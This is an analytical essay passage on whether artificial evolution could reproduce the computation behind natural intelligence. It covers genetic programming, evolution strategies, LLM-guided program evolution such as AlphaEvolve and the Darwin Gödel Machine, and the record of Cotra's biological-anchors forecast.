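One evolved circuit is an electrical filter that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the first, random generation had a single capacitor connecting the signal to ground. It filtered only a little, but that gave selection something to improve. The best circuit at the end of the run was a ladder with seven rungs, each with a capacitor and an inductor, and it would have infringed a patent that George Campbell received in 1917.

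Koza's group used five computers over 15 years:

| Computer | Years | Relative speed | Human-competitive results | Most advanced kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Lisp machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64 Transtech processors | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | Results unrelated to patents |
| 64 Parsytec processors | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | Twentieth-century patented inventions |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits complete with their physical layout |
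| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | Twenty-first-century patented inventions |

The group then ran the last machine for 28.8 days instead of the usual three or four, which brought the total increase in computation to about 130,000 times. The long runs produced two new inventions in industrial control, for which the group received a US patent.

Results clearly improved as computing power increased, but each tenfold increase brought only about one step on this scale. The group's methods also improved over the period, so hardware doesn't account for all of the improvement. The Pentium machine was 68 times as fast as the Parsytec and produced the same number of human-competitive results, but in less time and on harder problems.

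The 28.8 days came to about 9 × 10^17 processor cycles. If a cycle counts as one FLOP, that matches less than a ten-millionth of a second of evolution's computation on Cotra's figures. The evolution anchor is 23 orders of magnitude larger, and nobody knows what kind of invention each further tenfold increase in compute would produce.

Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden evolved an antenna that flew on NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in 2006. Their genetic code worked like drawing instructions, with each step adding a straight piece of wire of a given length and angle. Almost any sequence of steps produces some kind of antenna, and a simulator can calculate how well it works.

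Engineers understand antennas and circuits well enough to have built good simulators for them, but the simulators take a lot of computation to run. Koza reports that for most of the 76 results, simulating the candidates took more computer time than the genetic programming itself. The evolution anchor leaves out this kind of computation.

### Why evolved software stayed small

Genetic programming has had much less success with ordinary software than with circuits or antennas. By 2018 nobody had evolved, from scratch and without human help, a program that would take an experienced programmer an hour to write. AI Programmer, a system by Becker and Gottschlich, took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and about six million for one that printed "I love all humans". Guessing the 17 characters of that sentence one at a time, from a hundred possible characters and being told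 when each was correct, would take at most 1,700 guesses.

One explanation is a shortage of computing power. By a rough estimate, living cells have copied 10^48 letters of DNA, and no computer has done a comparable amount of work. But that difference doesn't show that artificial evolution would succeed with as much computation. It is also hard to believe that six million generations were too few for a 17-character message.

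Program code may be poorly suited to mutation. A program will usually not run at all if we remove a bracket, whereas a circuit that loses a component will usually still do something. Ray avoided this problem in Tierra by inventing a language in which most mutants still worked, but people don't write useful software in that language.

The fitness function is another obstacle. It's easy to score a filter by comparing its output with the desired output at each frequency. An operating system has no comparable score, and specifying everything it should do is a large part of the work of writing it. People could judge every candidate themselves, but that would limit selection to the speed of human judgement.

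Evolved software became useful only when language models began to write the variants. This fits better with the explanation that program code was hard to improve through earlier kinds of mutation, in which case evolved programs should have stayed small until the method of mutation changed. If computing power had been the main obstacle, they should have grown steadily as hardware improved.

### How evolution strategies work

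The parameters of a neural network are a better material for mutation than program code, because a small change in a number usually makes a small change in behaviour. Evolution strategies, which trained POET's walkers, take advantage of this. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied to language models, each round has four steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the network. To each parameter of copy *i*, add a random number drawn from a bell curve and multiplied by a small constant. The random numbers, before multiplication, form a list called ε*ᵢ*.
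2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Convert each score to *Zᵢ*, the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the average.
4. Move the original network's parameters, θ, by a weighted average of the random changes:

new θ = θ + (α / *N*) × (*Z*₁ε₁ + *Z*₂ε₂ + … + *Z*ₙε*ₙ*), with *n* = *N*

Here α sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has two parameters, and only the first affects the score. One copy adds (1, 0.5) to them and scores 12, while another adds (−1, 0.5) and scores 8. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, so *Z* is 1 for the first copy and −1 for the second. With α = 1, the update is half of (1, 0.5) − (−1, 0.5), which is (1, 0). The first parameter rises, and the second stays the same because its changes cancel out when weighted by *Z*.

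Gradient descent gets the same information without guessing, by using backpropagation. This procedure works backwards through the network and calculates how the score would respond to a small change in each parameter. Calculating this for all the parameters together takes only about three times as much computation as running the network once.

Evolution strategies are still useful when nobody can calculate these slopes, for example because a program only marks each answer right or wrong. They also need less memory. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) estimates that training a language model with 30 billion parameters takes about 600 gigabytes with a standard gradient method, but about 60 with random perturbations.

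### A thousand parameters and a billion

In the two-parameter example, the useless changes cancelled exactly. They rarely do, and the error grows with the number of parameters. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, give a formula for it. They try each random perturbation in both directions, by adding it and then subtracting it, and average the resulting estimates of the gradient. If the perturbations are small,

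squared error / squared length of the true gradient = (*d* − 1) / *n*

where *d* is the number of parameters and *n* the number of perturbations.

When a network has a thousand parameters, estimating the gradient from a thousand perturbations gives an error about as large as the gradient. The estimate then points about 45 degrees away from the steepest direction, which is good enough to make progress. A network with a billion parameters needs a billion perturbations for the same accuracy. Each trial also takes a million times as much computation, because the network is a million times larger, so one training step takes a trillion times as much.

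The table shows the computation for one step on one training example. We assume that running a network takes two FLOP per parameter and that backpropagation triples this.

| | 1,000 parameters | A billion parameters | A billion parameters, 1,000 directions that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations needed | 1,000 | 10^9 | 1,000 |
| FLOP with perturbations | 4 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^12 |
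| FLOP with backpropagation | 6 × 10^3 | 6 × 10^9 | 6 × 10^9 |
| Ratio | 670 | 670 million | 670 |

A real training step for a language model might use a million words instead of one example. At the rate in the middle column, all the computation that went into GPT-4 would be enough for about five steps. Using fewer perturbations reduces the computation per step, but it doesn't generally avoid the extra computation overall, because less accurate estimates require smaller steps, and therefore more of them.

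The last column shows how a large network can avoid this problem if its effective dimension is low. Suppose it has a billion parameters, but its score depends on only a thousand combinations of them. Errors in all other directions then don't affect the score, so a thousand perturbations are again enough.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, express this as a formula. In their model, the random part of each update lowers the expected improvement by

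α² × (total curvature) / 2*N*

where the total curvature adds up how sharply the score bends downwards in every direction. The number of parameters doesn't appear. If the landscape is almost flat in nearly all directions, the total can be small even for a network with billions of parameters, and a small *N* will do.

### Small networks and borrowed gradients

The first successes with larger networks came in 2017, when Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train networks to play Atari video games. An hour of training on 720 processor cores gave results comparable to those of a leading reinforcement learning method after a day on 32 cores, so the two methods used about the same number of core-hours. Evolution strategies needed more game play, but less computation for each unit of play.

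Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues at Uber used a genetic algorithm that did no averaging. It only mutated networks and kept the best ones, yet it evolved networks with about four million parameters that played games well. On some games, even networks chosen at random beat established methods, which suggests that those games were a fairly easy test.

Evolution compares less well with gradient descent where exact gradients are available. In the same year, Xingwen Zhang, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley trained an image classifier with about three million parameters. Evolution strategies could match backpropagation step for step, but only with populations of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Running thousands of trials per step takes far more computation than one pass of backpropagation. Still, thousands is far fewer than three million, so the effective dimension must already have been well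 below the number of parameters.

In 2019 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used evolution to search for layouts of image classifiers, and gradient descent to train the parameters of every candidate. Selection therefore only had to choose among layouts, which a short genome can describe. The search ran on 450 graphics processors for about a week. A reinforcement learning search on the same hardware, which also trained its candidates by gradient descent, found designs of similar quality but took longer.

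AutoML-Zero (Real et al., 2020) started from empty programs and basic mathematical operations, and scored each program on how well it learned simple tasks. Evolution did better than random search, by a margin that grew as the tasks got harder. It produced, among other algorithms, small neural networks trained by gradient descent. This is one of the better results for artificial selection, since nobody had supplied the idea of a gradient. It also suggests that selection, if run for long enough, may reach a point where the best thing to evolve is a different way of learning.

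### Thirty perturbations for seven billion parameters

Until 2025 most researchers assumed that evolution strategies could not handle the billions of parameters in a language model. Qiu and colleagues then used evolution strategies to fine-tune such models, or train them further on a particular task, with only 30 perturbations per round. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 by answering 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

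They compared evolution strategies with the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO, and gave every method the same number of trials. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
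| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues' result is impressive, but the reinforcement learning methods they beat also lacked exact gradients of the score. A Countdown answer is right or wrong, and no formula connects that verdict smoothly to the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning therefore also relies on random trials, sampling different answers and making the successful ones more likely. The experiment showed that randomly changing the model can work better than randomly varying its answers, but not that either can compete with backpropagation when exact gradients are available.

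*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that makes large populations practical. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an ordinary perturbation needs nearly 17 million random numbers. EGGROLL draws one random number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and fills each cell with the product of its row and column numbers. Each perturbation is much less varied, but the average of many can still change the table in any direction. For models with a billion parameters, this made training about a hundred times faster.

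On Countdown, EGGROLL raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) then halved the number of trials by testing each perturbation in one direction instead of two. Given equal running time on 14 fine-tuning tasks, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, this version did significantly better on 11 and significantly worse on none.

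Evolution strategies do not always have this advantage over reinforcement learning, though. In *DART-ES*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Ordinary evolution strategies averaged 72.07%, GRPO 73.26%, and an improved evolution strategy that weights problems by difficulty 73.53%. These small differences give little reason to choose one method over another, but evolution strategies also need less memory.

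### Progress from offspring that are all worse

In these fine-tuning runs, Dailey and colleagues noticed that partway through training, all 30 altered copies scored worse than the original model in round after round, yet the model kept improving.

Every perturbed copy gets worse because any large random change damages a well-tuned network. Some copies are less damaged than others because part of their random change happened to point in a good direction. The update adds the changes from these copies, subtracts those from the worst copies, and takes a much smaller step in the resulting direction. In a model with seven billion parameters, that step still moves the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. This does little harm because moving in the irrelevant directions hardly affects the model.

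Natural selection can't work this way, because if every mutant is worse than its parent, a population can at best preserve the parent. The negative weights in the formula also act roughly as if an animal's early death caused its relatives to inherit the opposite of its mutations, which doesn't happen in nature. Although evolution strategies are evolutionary in name and origin, in these runs they behave more like noisy gradient descent.

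Dailey and colleagues also tried something closer to ordinary selection. They kept only the best of the 30 perturbations and shrank it to the size of a normal update. The model still improved, but clearly less than with the full average. Training was also slower when they instead made the perturbations small enough for some copies to beat the original, because noise hid the small differences in score. The success of evolution strategies at this scale is therefore only weak evidence about what mutation and survival could do with the same computation.

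### Starting from nothing

All the fine-tuned models had already learned language by gradient descent, and *Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests that this matters a lot. It reports that networks that do better at a particular task are common near the parameters of a large, well-trained model, but so rare near those of a small model that finding them takes something like gradient descent. For the large model, trying random perturbations, keeping the best few and combining their answers by vote was competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. Gradient training had apparently brought the model to a region where almost any search would work.

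A rerun of evolution would have to start without this help, so training from scratch is a fairer test. Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, trained a model with 355 million parameters on web text, once using exact gradients and once by testing a single random direction and its opposite at each step. The second method takes slightly less computation than backpropagation.

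With exact gradients, the model's error, or loss, fell below 3.0. With random directions, it levelled off near 8.5 after a few thousand steps. At a loss of 3.0, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing the next word or word fragment from 20 equally likely options, compared with nearly 5,000 at a loss of 8.5.

Ma and colleagues give a geometric explanation for the failure. A random direction in *d* dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient, and the cosine of the angle between them averages about √(2/(π*d*)) in absolute value. For 355 million parameters that is about 0.00004, where 1 would mean the directions were perfectly aligned. They argue that fine-tuning avoids the problem because it can adjust a small set of parameters. This can't be the whole explanation, since Qiu and colleagues perturbed every parameter in their models. A low effective dimension after gradient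 training explains both results better.

Using many more perturbations does improve results. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch, with a population of up to 1,048,576. The model reached 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a network of similar dimensions trained by simple gradient descent on the same amount of data per step. But the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two networks also had different designs, and few people would now choose such a simple gradient method for a language model. EGGROLL may be attractive when data is scarce and computation is plentiful, but it achieved far less per FLOP than gradient descent in this test.

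Chaubard and colleagues instead held computation fixed, at about 150 GPU-hours for a model with 8.4 million parameters. With 64, 256 and 1,024 perturbations per step, the losses were 2.00, 2.11 and 2.00. More perturbations made each step more accurate but left time for fewer steps. The researchers' version of EGGROLL reached 2.21. The best result, 1.76, came from splitting the model into two halves that trained separately on different kinds of text, so that each search had fewer dimensions. The researchers still calculated exact gradients for this model's output layer.

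### What gradients do to the anchor

The efficiency of artificial selection therefore depends on the search problem. It can compete with other methods when exact gradients are unavailable, or when the genome is short, as with antennas and network layouts. When it has to set millions of parameters from scratch, it makes much less progress per FLOP than gradient descent.

We can't apply the same ratio to nature, because natural selection never tuned synapses one at a time. A human brain has about 10^14 synapses, but Worden estimates that its design contains at most about ten million bits. Selection searched among these much shorter descriptions, and each brain adjusted its own synapses by learning. A dimension penalty based on ten million is far smaller than one based on 10^14. Programmers who evolve network parameters directly make the search harder than it was in nature.

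Even so, the evidence makes the evolution anchor a looser upper bound on the computation needed for AI. If the table's penalty for a search in ten million dimensions roughly applied to nature, an exact gradient would have cut the computation by a factor of nearly seven million, from 10^41 FLOP to between 10^34 and 10^35, about the size of Kokotajlo's imagined projects. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the effective dimension of nature's search, and nobody could calculate a gradient for an animal's reproductive success. But engineers can choose problems that do have gradients, such as predicting text, which gives them an advantage that evolution lacked.

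That advantage doesn't help anyone who uses the anchor as proof that AI is feasible even if machine learning stalls, because that proof has to rely on selection alone.

How far selection falls behind gradient descent in larger networks depends on whether the effective dimension of training from scratch grows with the network. If the dimension stays about the same, EGGROLL's 180-fold disadvantage might too, and eight more doublings of available computation would make up for it. If the dimension grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the disadvantage would be 180,000-fold in a network a thousand times larger. Researchers could test this by repeating EGGROLL's comparison at several network sizes, using a modern gradient method.

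## Language models as the source of variation

Random changes break most programs, which is one reason why genetic programming produced so little software. A language model trained on human code can instead propose the kind of change a programmer might make. Since 2023 several systems have used language models as variation operators in a loop with four steps:

1. Choose programs from a store of earlier candidates, usually favouring those with high scores.
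2. Give them to a language model and ask for an improved version.
3. Run the new program and score it automatically.
4. Add it to the store, where it may become a parent.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's version of this loop, as mimicking natural selection. The language model introduces variation, and the scorer is the fitness function. The agents in TerraLingua also ran on a language model, but in AlphaEvolve the model writes the offspring.

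FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, used the loop on the cap set problem. The task is to find the largest set of points with no three on a line, on a grid with three positions in each dimension. On a three-by-three grid whose lines wrap around the edges, the largest such set has four points. In higher dimensions there are far too many sets to check. FunSearch's language model wrote a short function that gave every point a priority, and a fixed procedure used these priorities to build a set. The search found larger sets than any known before.

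People also helped during the search. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the researchers could read the evolved functions, noticed symmetries in the solutions, and restricted the search to symmetric sets.

In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) tried to use fewer candidates. Their system filters out proposals that are too similar to existing programs, and relies more on whichever of several language models has produced the largest improvements. It packed 26 circles into a square with a slightly larger total radius than AlphaEvolve had. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the candidates are programs that rewrite their own code.

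| System | What it evolved | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | A function of 10 to 20 lines | Millions |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs of up to hundreds of lines | Thousands |
| ShinkaEvolve | A program that packs 26 circles | 150 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent | 80 |
| AI Programmer (random mutation) | A program that prints a 17-character sentence | About six million generations |

The tasks differ too much for the ratio of these counts to be meaningful. FunSearch's developers made a closer comparison by also trying genetic algorithms with random mutation. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) reports that these algorithms could not find the admissible sets (a related kind of set) that FunSearch had found. A different language model also failed, so using a language model did not guarantee success.

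### Fifteen mutations to a faster multiplication

The best-known result in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it twice to 4 × 4 matrices, first to blocks and then within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49. For the next 56 years, nobody found a method of this kind that used fewer than 49 and worked for ordinary or complex numbers.

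Each such method corresponds to a sum of simple terms that must reproduce a fixed three-dimensional table of numbers, and each term requires one multiplication. The researchers' first program searched for these terms in a standard way, starting with random values and using gradient descent to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve's task was to improve this search program.

The scorer ran each new program from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of terms the program achieved and how often it reached that number. It rounded the values to whole or half numbers before checking them, because a method with even tiny errors would not count. The language model's prompt included an instruction to aim for whole or half numbers.

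The best program was 15 mutations away from the first. It started from smaller random values, added noise to help the search escape poor solutions, and penalised values far from whole or half numbers. It also replaced the optimiser, Adam, with a later variant, AdamW. Novikov and colleagues say only that AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of candidates.

If the run tried 5,000 candidates, or about 330 for each of the 15 mutations, we can estimate how much information selection contributed. Choosing one candidate out of 330 supplies at most log2(330), or about 8.4 bits, so all 15 choices supply at most about 126 bits. That is enough to specify about 16 characters of text, but the published changes made the program about 150 lines longer. The prompts also gave the model some information by including the scores of earlier programs. Still, nearly all the content of the new code must have come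 from the model's training and the prompt.

The change to AdamW shows how much the language model's training helped. To give AdamW its extra setting, the program needed seven code symbols in the right order. If a random mutation inserted seven symbols from a list of 100, it would produce that sequence once in 10^14 attempts. The language model had learned about AdamW from human research. In another example in the paper, its output for the same change includes the explanation that AdamW "is generally a better choice than Adam".

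A small amount of information can still be indispensable. Without the scorer, nobody would have known which of the thousands of plausible programs worked.

### Selection or repeated sampling?

Novikov and colleagues tested how much evolution mattered by giving the language model the same first program every time, so that no improvements could accumulate. Results were worse on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central one. Using only a small language model also worsened results on matrix multiplication.

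The first of these tests removes selection, but it also prevents the model from seeing its earlier attempts. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) separates the two effects with two simpler methods. One asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other works in rounds and shows the model a random sample of the previous round's programs that ran successfully. Neither method gives higher-scoring programs a better chance of becoming parents.

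With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. On ten programming contests, with 50 candidates per problem, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. At these budgets, choosing good parents added little to having a capable model produce many programs and keeping the best.

The mathematical comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and selection may matter more in longer searches. For the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. But AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance, so we can't attribute the difference to selection. Gideoni and colleagues also cite later work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple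 evolutionary system rivalled AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

The design of the search can make some difference. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat both ShinkaEvolve and another evolutionary system on six of nine problems with matched budgets. The comparison was between evolutionary systems, so it doesn't settle whether the best of them beat simple sampling.

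How people set up the problem often mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method they tried then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

Prompts also contain expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing circles stated the best known result, suggested placing circles at corners and edges, and named the optimisation routine SLSQP. The record-breaking program used this placement and SLSQP. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached the record in all three of Gideoni and colleagues' runs, but with a prompt containing little expert knowledge, it did so in only one of three. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts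 using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

### What changes during a run

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs of four such agents, each run 100 steps long. The best program was typically only four to six generations from the first, so most steps went into branches that did not lead to it. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

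Much of the later progress came from adjusting numerical constants. Pelleriti and colleagues took single programs from the middle of runs and tuned their constants with a standard method, using 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run.

The researchers also went back to 36 moments at which a run had found a new best program and, for each one, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new ones typically achieved about 76% of the original score. Once the prompt contained the right earlier programs, the model could often produce something nearly as good, so most of these breakthroughs were not rare accidents that selection happened to catch.

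Edits that added an external library were the most likely to raise the score, with about 3.6 times the odds of other edits. Such edits would import human work directly, but the figure is uncertain because a language model sorted the edits into types, and this was the only type for which its labels did not agree well with a human checker's.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine with and without its archive

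A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. The candidates are coding agents, programs that let a language model read, edit and run code. Each parent examines its own results on programming tasks, proposes a new feature for itself and writes it. The new agent joins an archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

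The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from software projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| No archive: always modify the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Always modify the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Archive, but the first agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
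| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |

Without the archive, the system barely improved, because one bad change harmed every agent that came after it. When the system always modified the best agent, it achieved about two-thirds of the full gain on both benchmarks. The archive probably contributed to the rest of the gain by keeping weaker agents that later led to better ones. On SWE-bench, two of the changes that led to the best agent temporarily lowered the score.

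These results favour selection more than Gideoni and colleagues' do, partly because the tests differ. Simple sampling still compares many programs and keeps the best, whereas the version without an archive follows a single lineage and can't return to earlier programs.

Chance makes the exact differences uncertain. A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the Polyglot figures come from only 50 tasks. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the gain. When Zhang and colleagues tested the best Polyglot agent on the full benchmark, it solved 30.7% of the tasks, down from 38% on the 50-task set but still more than twice the first agent's 14.2%.

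Selection improved how the agents used a language model but did not change the model itself. The agents gained better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose between them. The benefit depended on the model and the task. When Zhang and colleagues gave the evolved SWE-bench agent a newer model, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent with the same model. On Polyglot, evolved tools raised that model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

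Researchers have since extended the approach. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (July 2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole families of related agents are. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (September 2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. It calls such systems "fully open-ended" and credits them with gains in several domains. But a system that can change every part of its program may still level off, and only long runs can show whether these systems do.

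### Language models in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) brought language models into Core War, a world much like those of early artificial life. In this 1984 programming game, programs called warriors fight in the memory of a simulated computer. As in BFF, code and data share the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents or itself. A warrior wins by making the others crash. Researchers had already evolved warriors by random mutation, but most of their methods worked only in small versions of the game.

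The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, received a short manual for the warriors' language and wrote or modified the programs. On its own, the model produced warriors that beat an average of only 1.7% of 294 human-designed warriors in a single attempt. A set of eight attempts included at least one winner against 22.1% of them.

Kumar and colleagues then evolved a separate specialist against each human warrior for 1,000 steps. Between them, the specialists could beat 89.1% of the human warriors, or 96.3% counting ties. On average, a single specialist could beat or tie only 27.9%, so most had adapted narrowly to their own opponents.

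The jump from 22.1% to 89.1% overstates the effect of selection, because the comparison is between eight attempts and 294 runs of 1,000 steps. A better test ran the same search without preserving different types of warrior, and the results were clearly worse. So in this game, how the search chose and kept candidates mattered. That makes sense, because the model had learned little about Core War in training, which left the results more dependent on selection.

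In the second experiment, each round evolved a new warrior against all the previous winners. Kumar and colleagues ran this 96 times from different starting points and tested the winners against human-written warriors that had played no part in their evolution. Later winners could generally beat or tie with more of them. The winners from different runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as different.

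This setup partly meets Stout and Spector's conditions for open-ended evolution. New opponents require new adaptations, and keeping the old opponents keeps earlier adaptations useful. But each new opponent changes the overall challenge less than the one before, and the warriors' behaviour changed more and more slowly. The experimenters also limited warriors to 100 instructions, so their complexity could not keep growing.

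### How much of this counts as evolution?

These systems show that selection can be productive when the variation is well informed, but the argument from evolutionary algorithms has to work without variants based on human text and code. AlphaEvolve's matrix method would be good evidence for the recapitulation premise if blind mutation had found it from the same starting program. It is much weaker evidence because the variants came from a model whose training had already covered AdamW.

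Counting candidates also leaves out the computation that informed variation requires. Suppose a language model uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each word fragment it reads or writes, and handles 10,000 fragments per candidate. Generating 5,000 candidates then takes 10^19 FLOP, not including scoring. That is about ten times the number of processor cycles in Koza's longest genetic programming run. Training the model takes far more, an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which is two million times as much as generating the 5,000 candidates.

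Even with training included, the total compute is tiny compared with the evolution anchor. But it leaves out the work of the people who wrote the training data, whose brains natural selection had already produced. An experiment meant to show that selection could produce human intelligence can't start with a variation operator built from human writing.

A defender of the evolutionary argument could reply that variation in nature isn't completely uninformed either. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful, but their effects depend on a genome that earlier selection has shaped. For example, a single mutation can lengthen all four limbs, and a duplicated gene starts out as a working gene. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe natural evolution as tending to increase the capacity to evolve.

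This is a good reason not to judge evolution by experiments that randomly mutate raw program code. The reply also makes it plausible that an artificial population could gradually improve its own source of variation.

Natural selection had to build the genome structure that helps produce useful variation, while AlphaEvolve was supplied with a language model. Much of that genome structure evolved before the first neurons, so the evolution anchor doesn't count the computation that produced it. A well-organised genome makes a mutant more likely to work at all, but it contains no description of a future goal. AlphaEvolve's language model is given a written goal and the results of earlier attempts, so it can propose changes aimed at that goal.

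Researchers could test the reply by starting with random mutation and training a model only on the mutations that succeeded. If later populations needed far fewer candidates on new problems, selection would have built an informed variation operator without human text. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a partial test, because its agents did better when they could improve the code that made the next change. But each change still relied on a language model trained on human text.

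## The record of evolution-based forecasts since 2020

Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The 2052 date now looks about twenty years too late. The blog's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The evolution anchor, though the largest number in the report, had very little to do with the error.

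### One badly wrong number

Cotra's forecast depended on growth in effective computation, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The retrospective reports that Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year and that it grew about 10.7-fold. Over six years, the expected rate compounds to a factor of about 2,200 and the actual rate to 1.5 million, which would have taken eleven years at the expected rate.

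About three-quarters of the difference, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from algorithms. Cotra expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. Cotra's main evidence was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a task that no system can do yet. Later research suggested that efficiency instead improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have more to discover.

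Cotra also left out the trend towards longer training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to this trend. Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate.

The choice of anchors mattered much less. According to the retrospective, the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the hypothesis of a brain-sized network trained on tasks that take hours to days. Removing just the two extremes, the evolution and lifetime anchors, also has little effect, by a rough calculation. Of the 50% chance by 2052, the evolution anchor contributes almost none of its 10% weight and the lifetime anchor nearly all of its 5%. The remaining hypotheses therefore supply 45 points out of 85, or 53%. Cotra's probability rises by about two points a year around then, so the median moves less than two years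 earlier.

The forecast's failure is therefore no evidence against the evolution anchor. Nor would the anchor deserve any credit if the median had been right.

### A hundred seconds of evolution

The largest training runs are still tiny compared with 10^41 FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian translation of a New York Times article, Bhatia (2026) gives an estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The last column of the table shows how long all animals together would take to perform each total, using Cotra's figure of 10^25 FLOP a second.

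| Training run | FLOP | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 15.7 | 2 seconds |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10^26 | More than 15 | Under 10 seconds |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 14.3 | 50 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 10^27 | 14 | Nearly 100 seconds |

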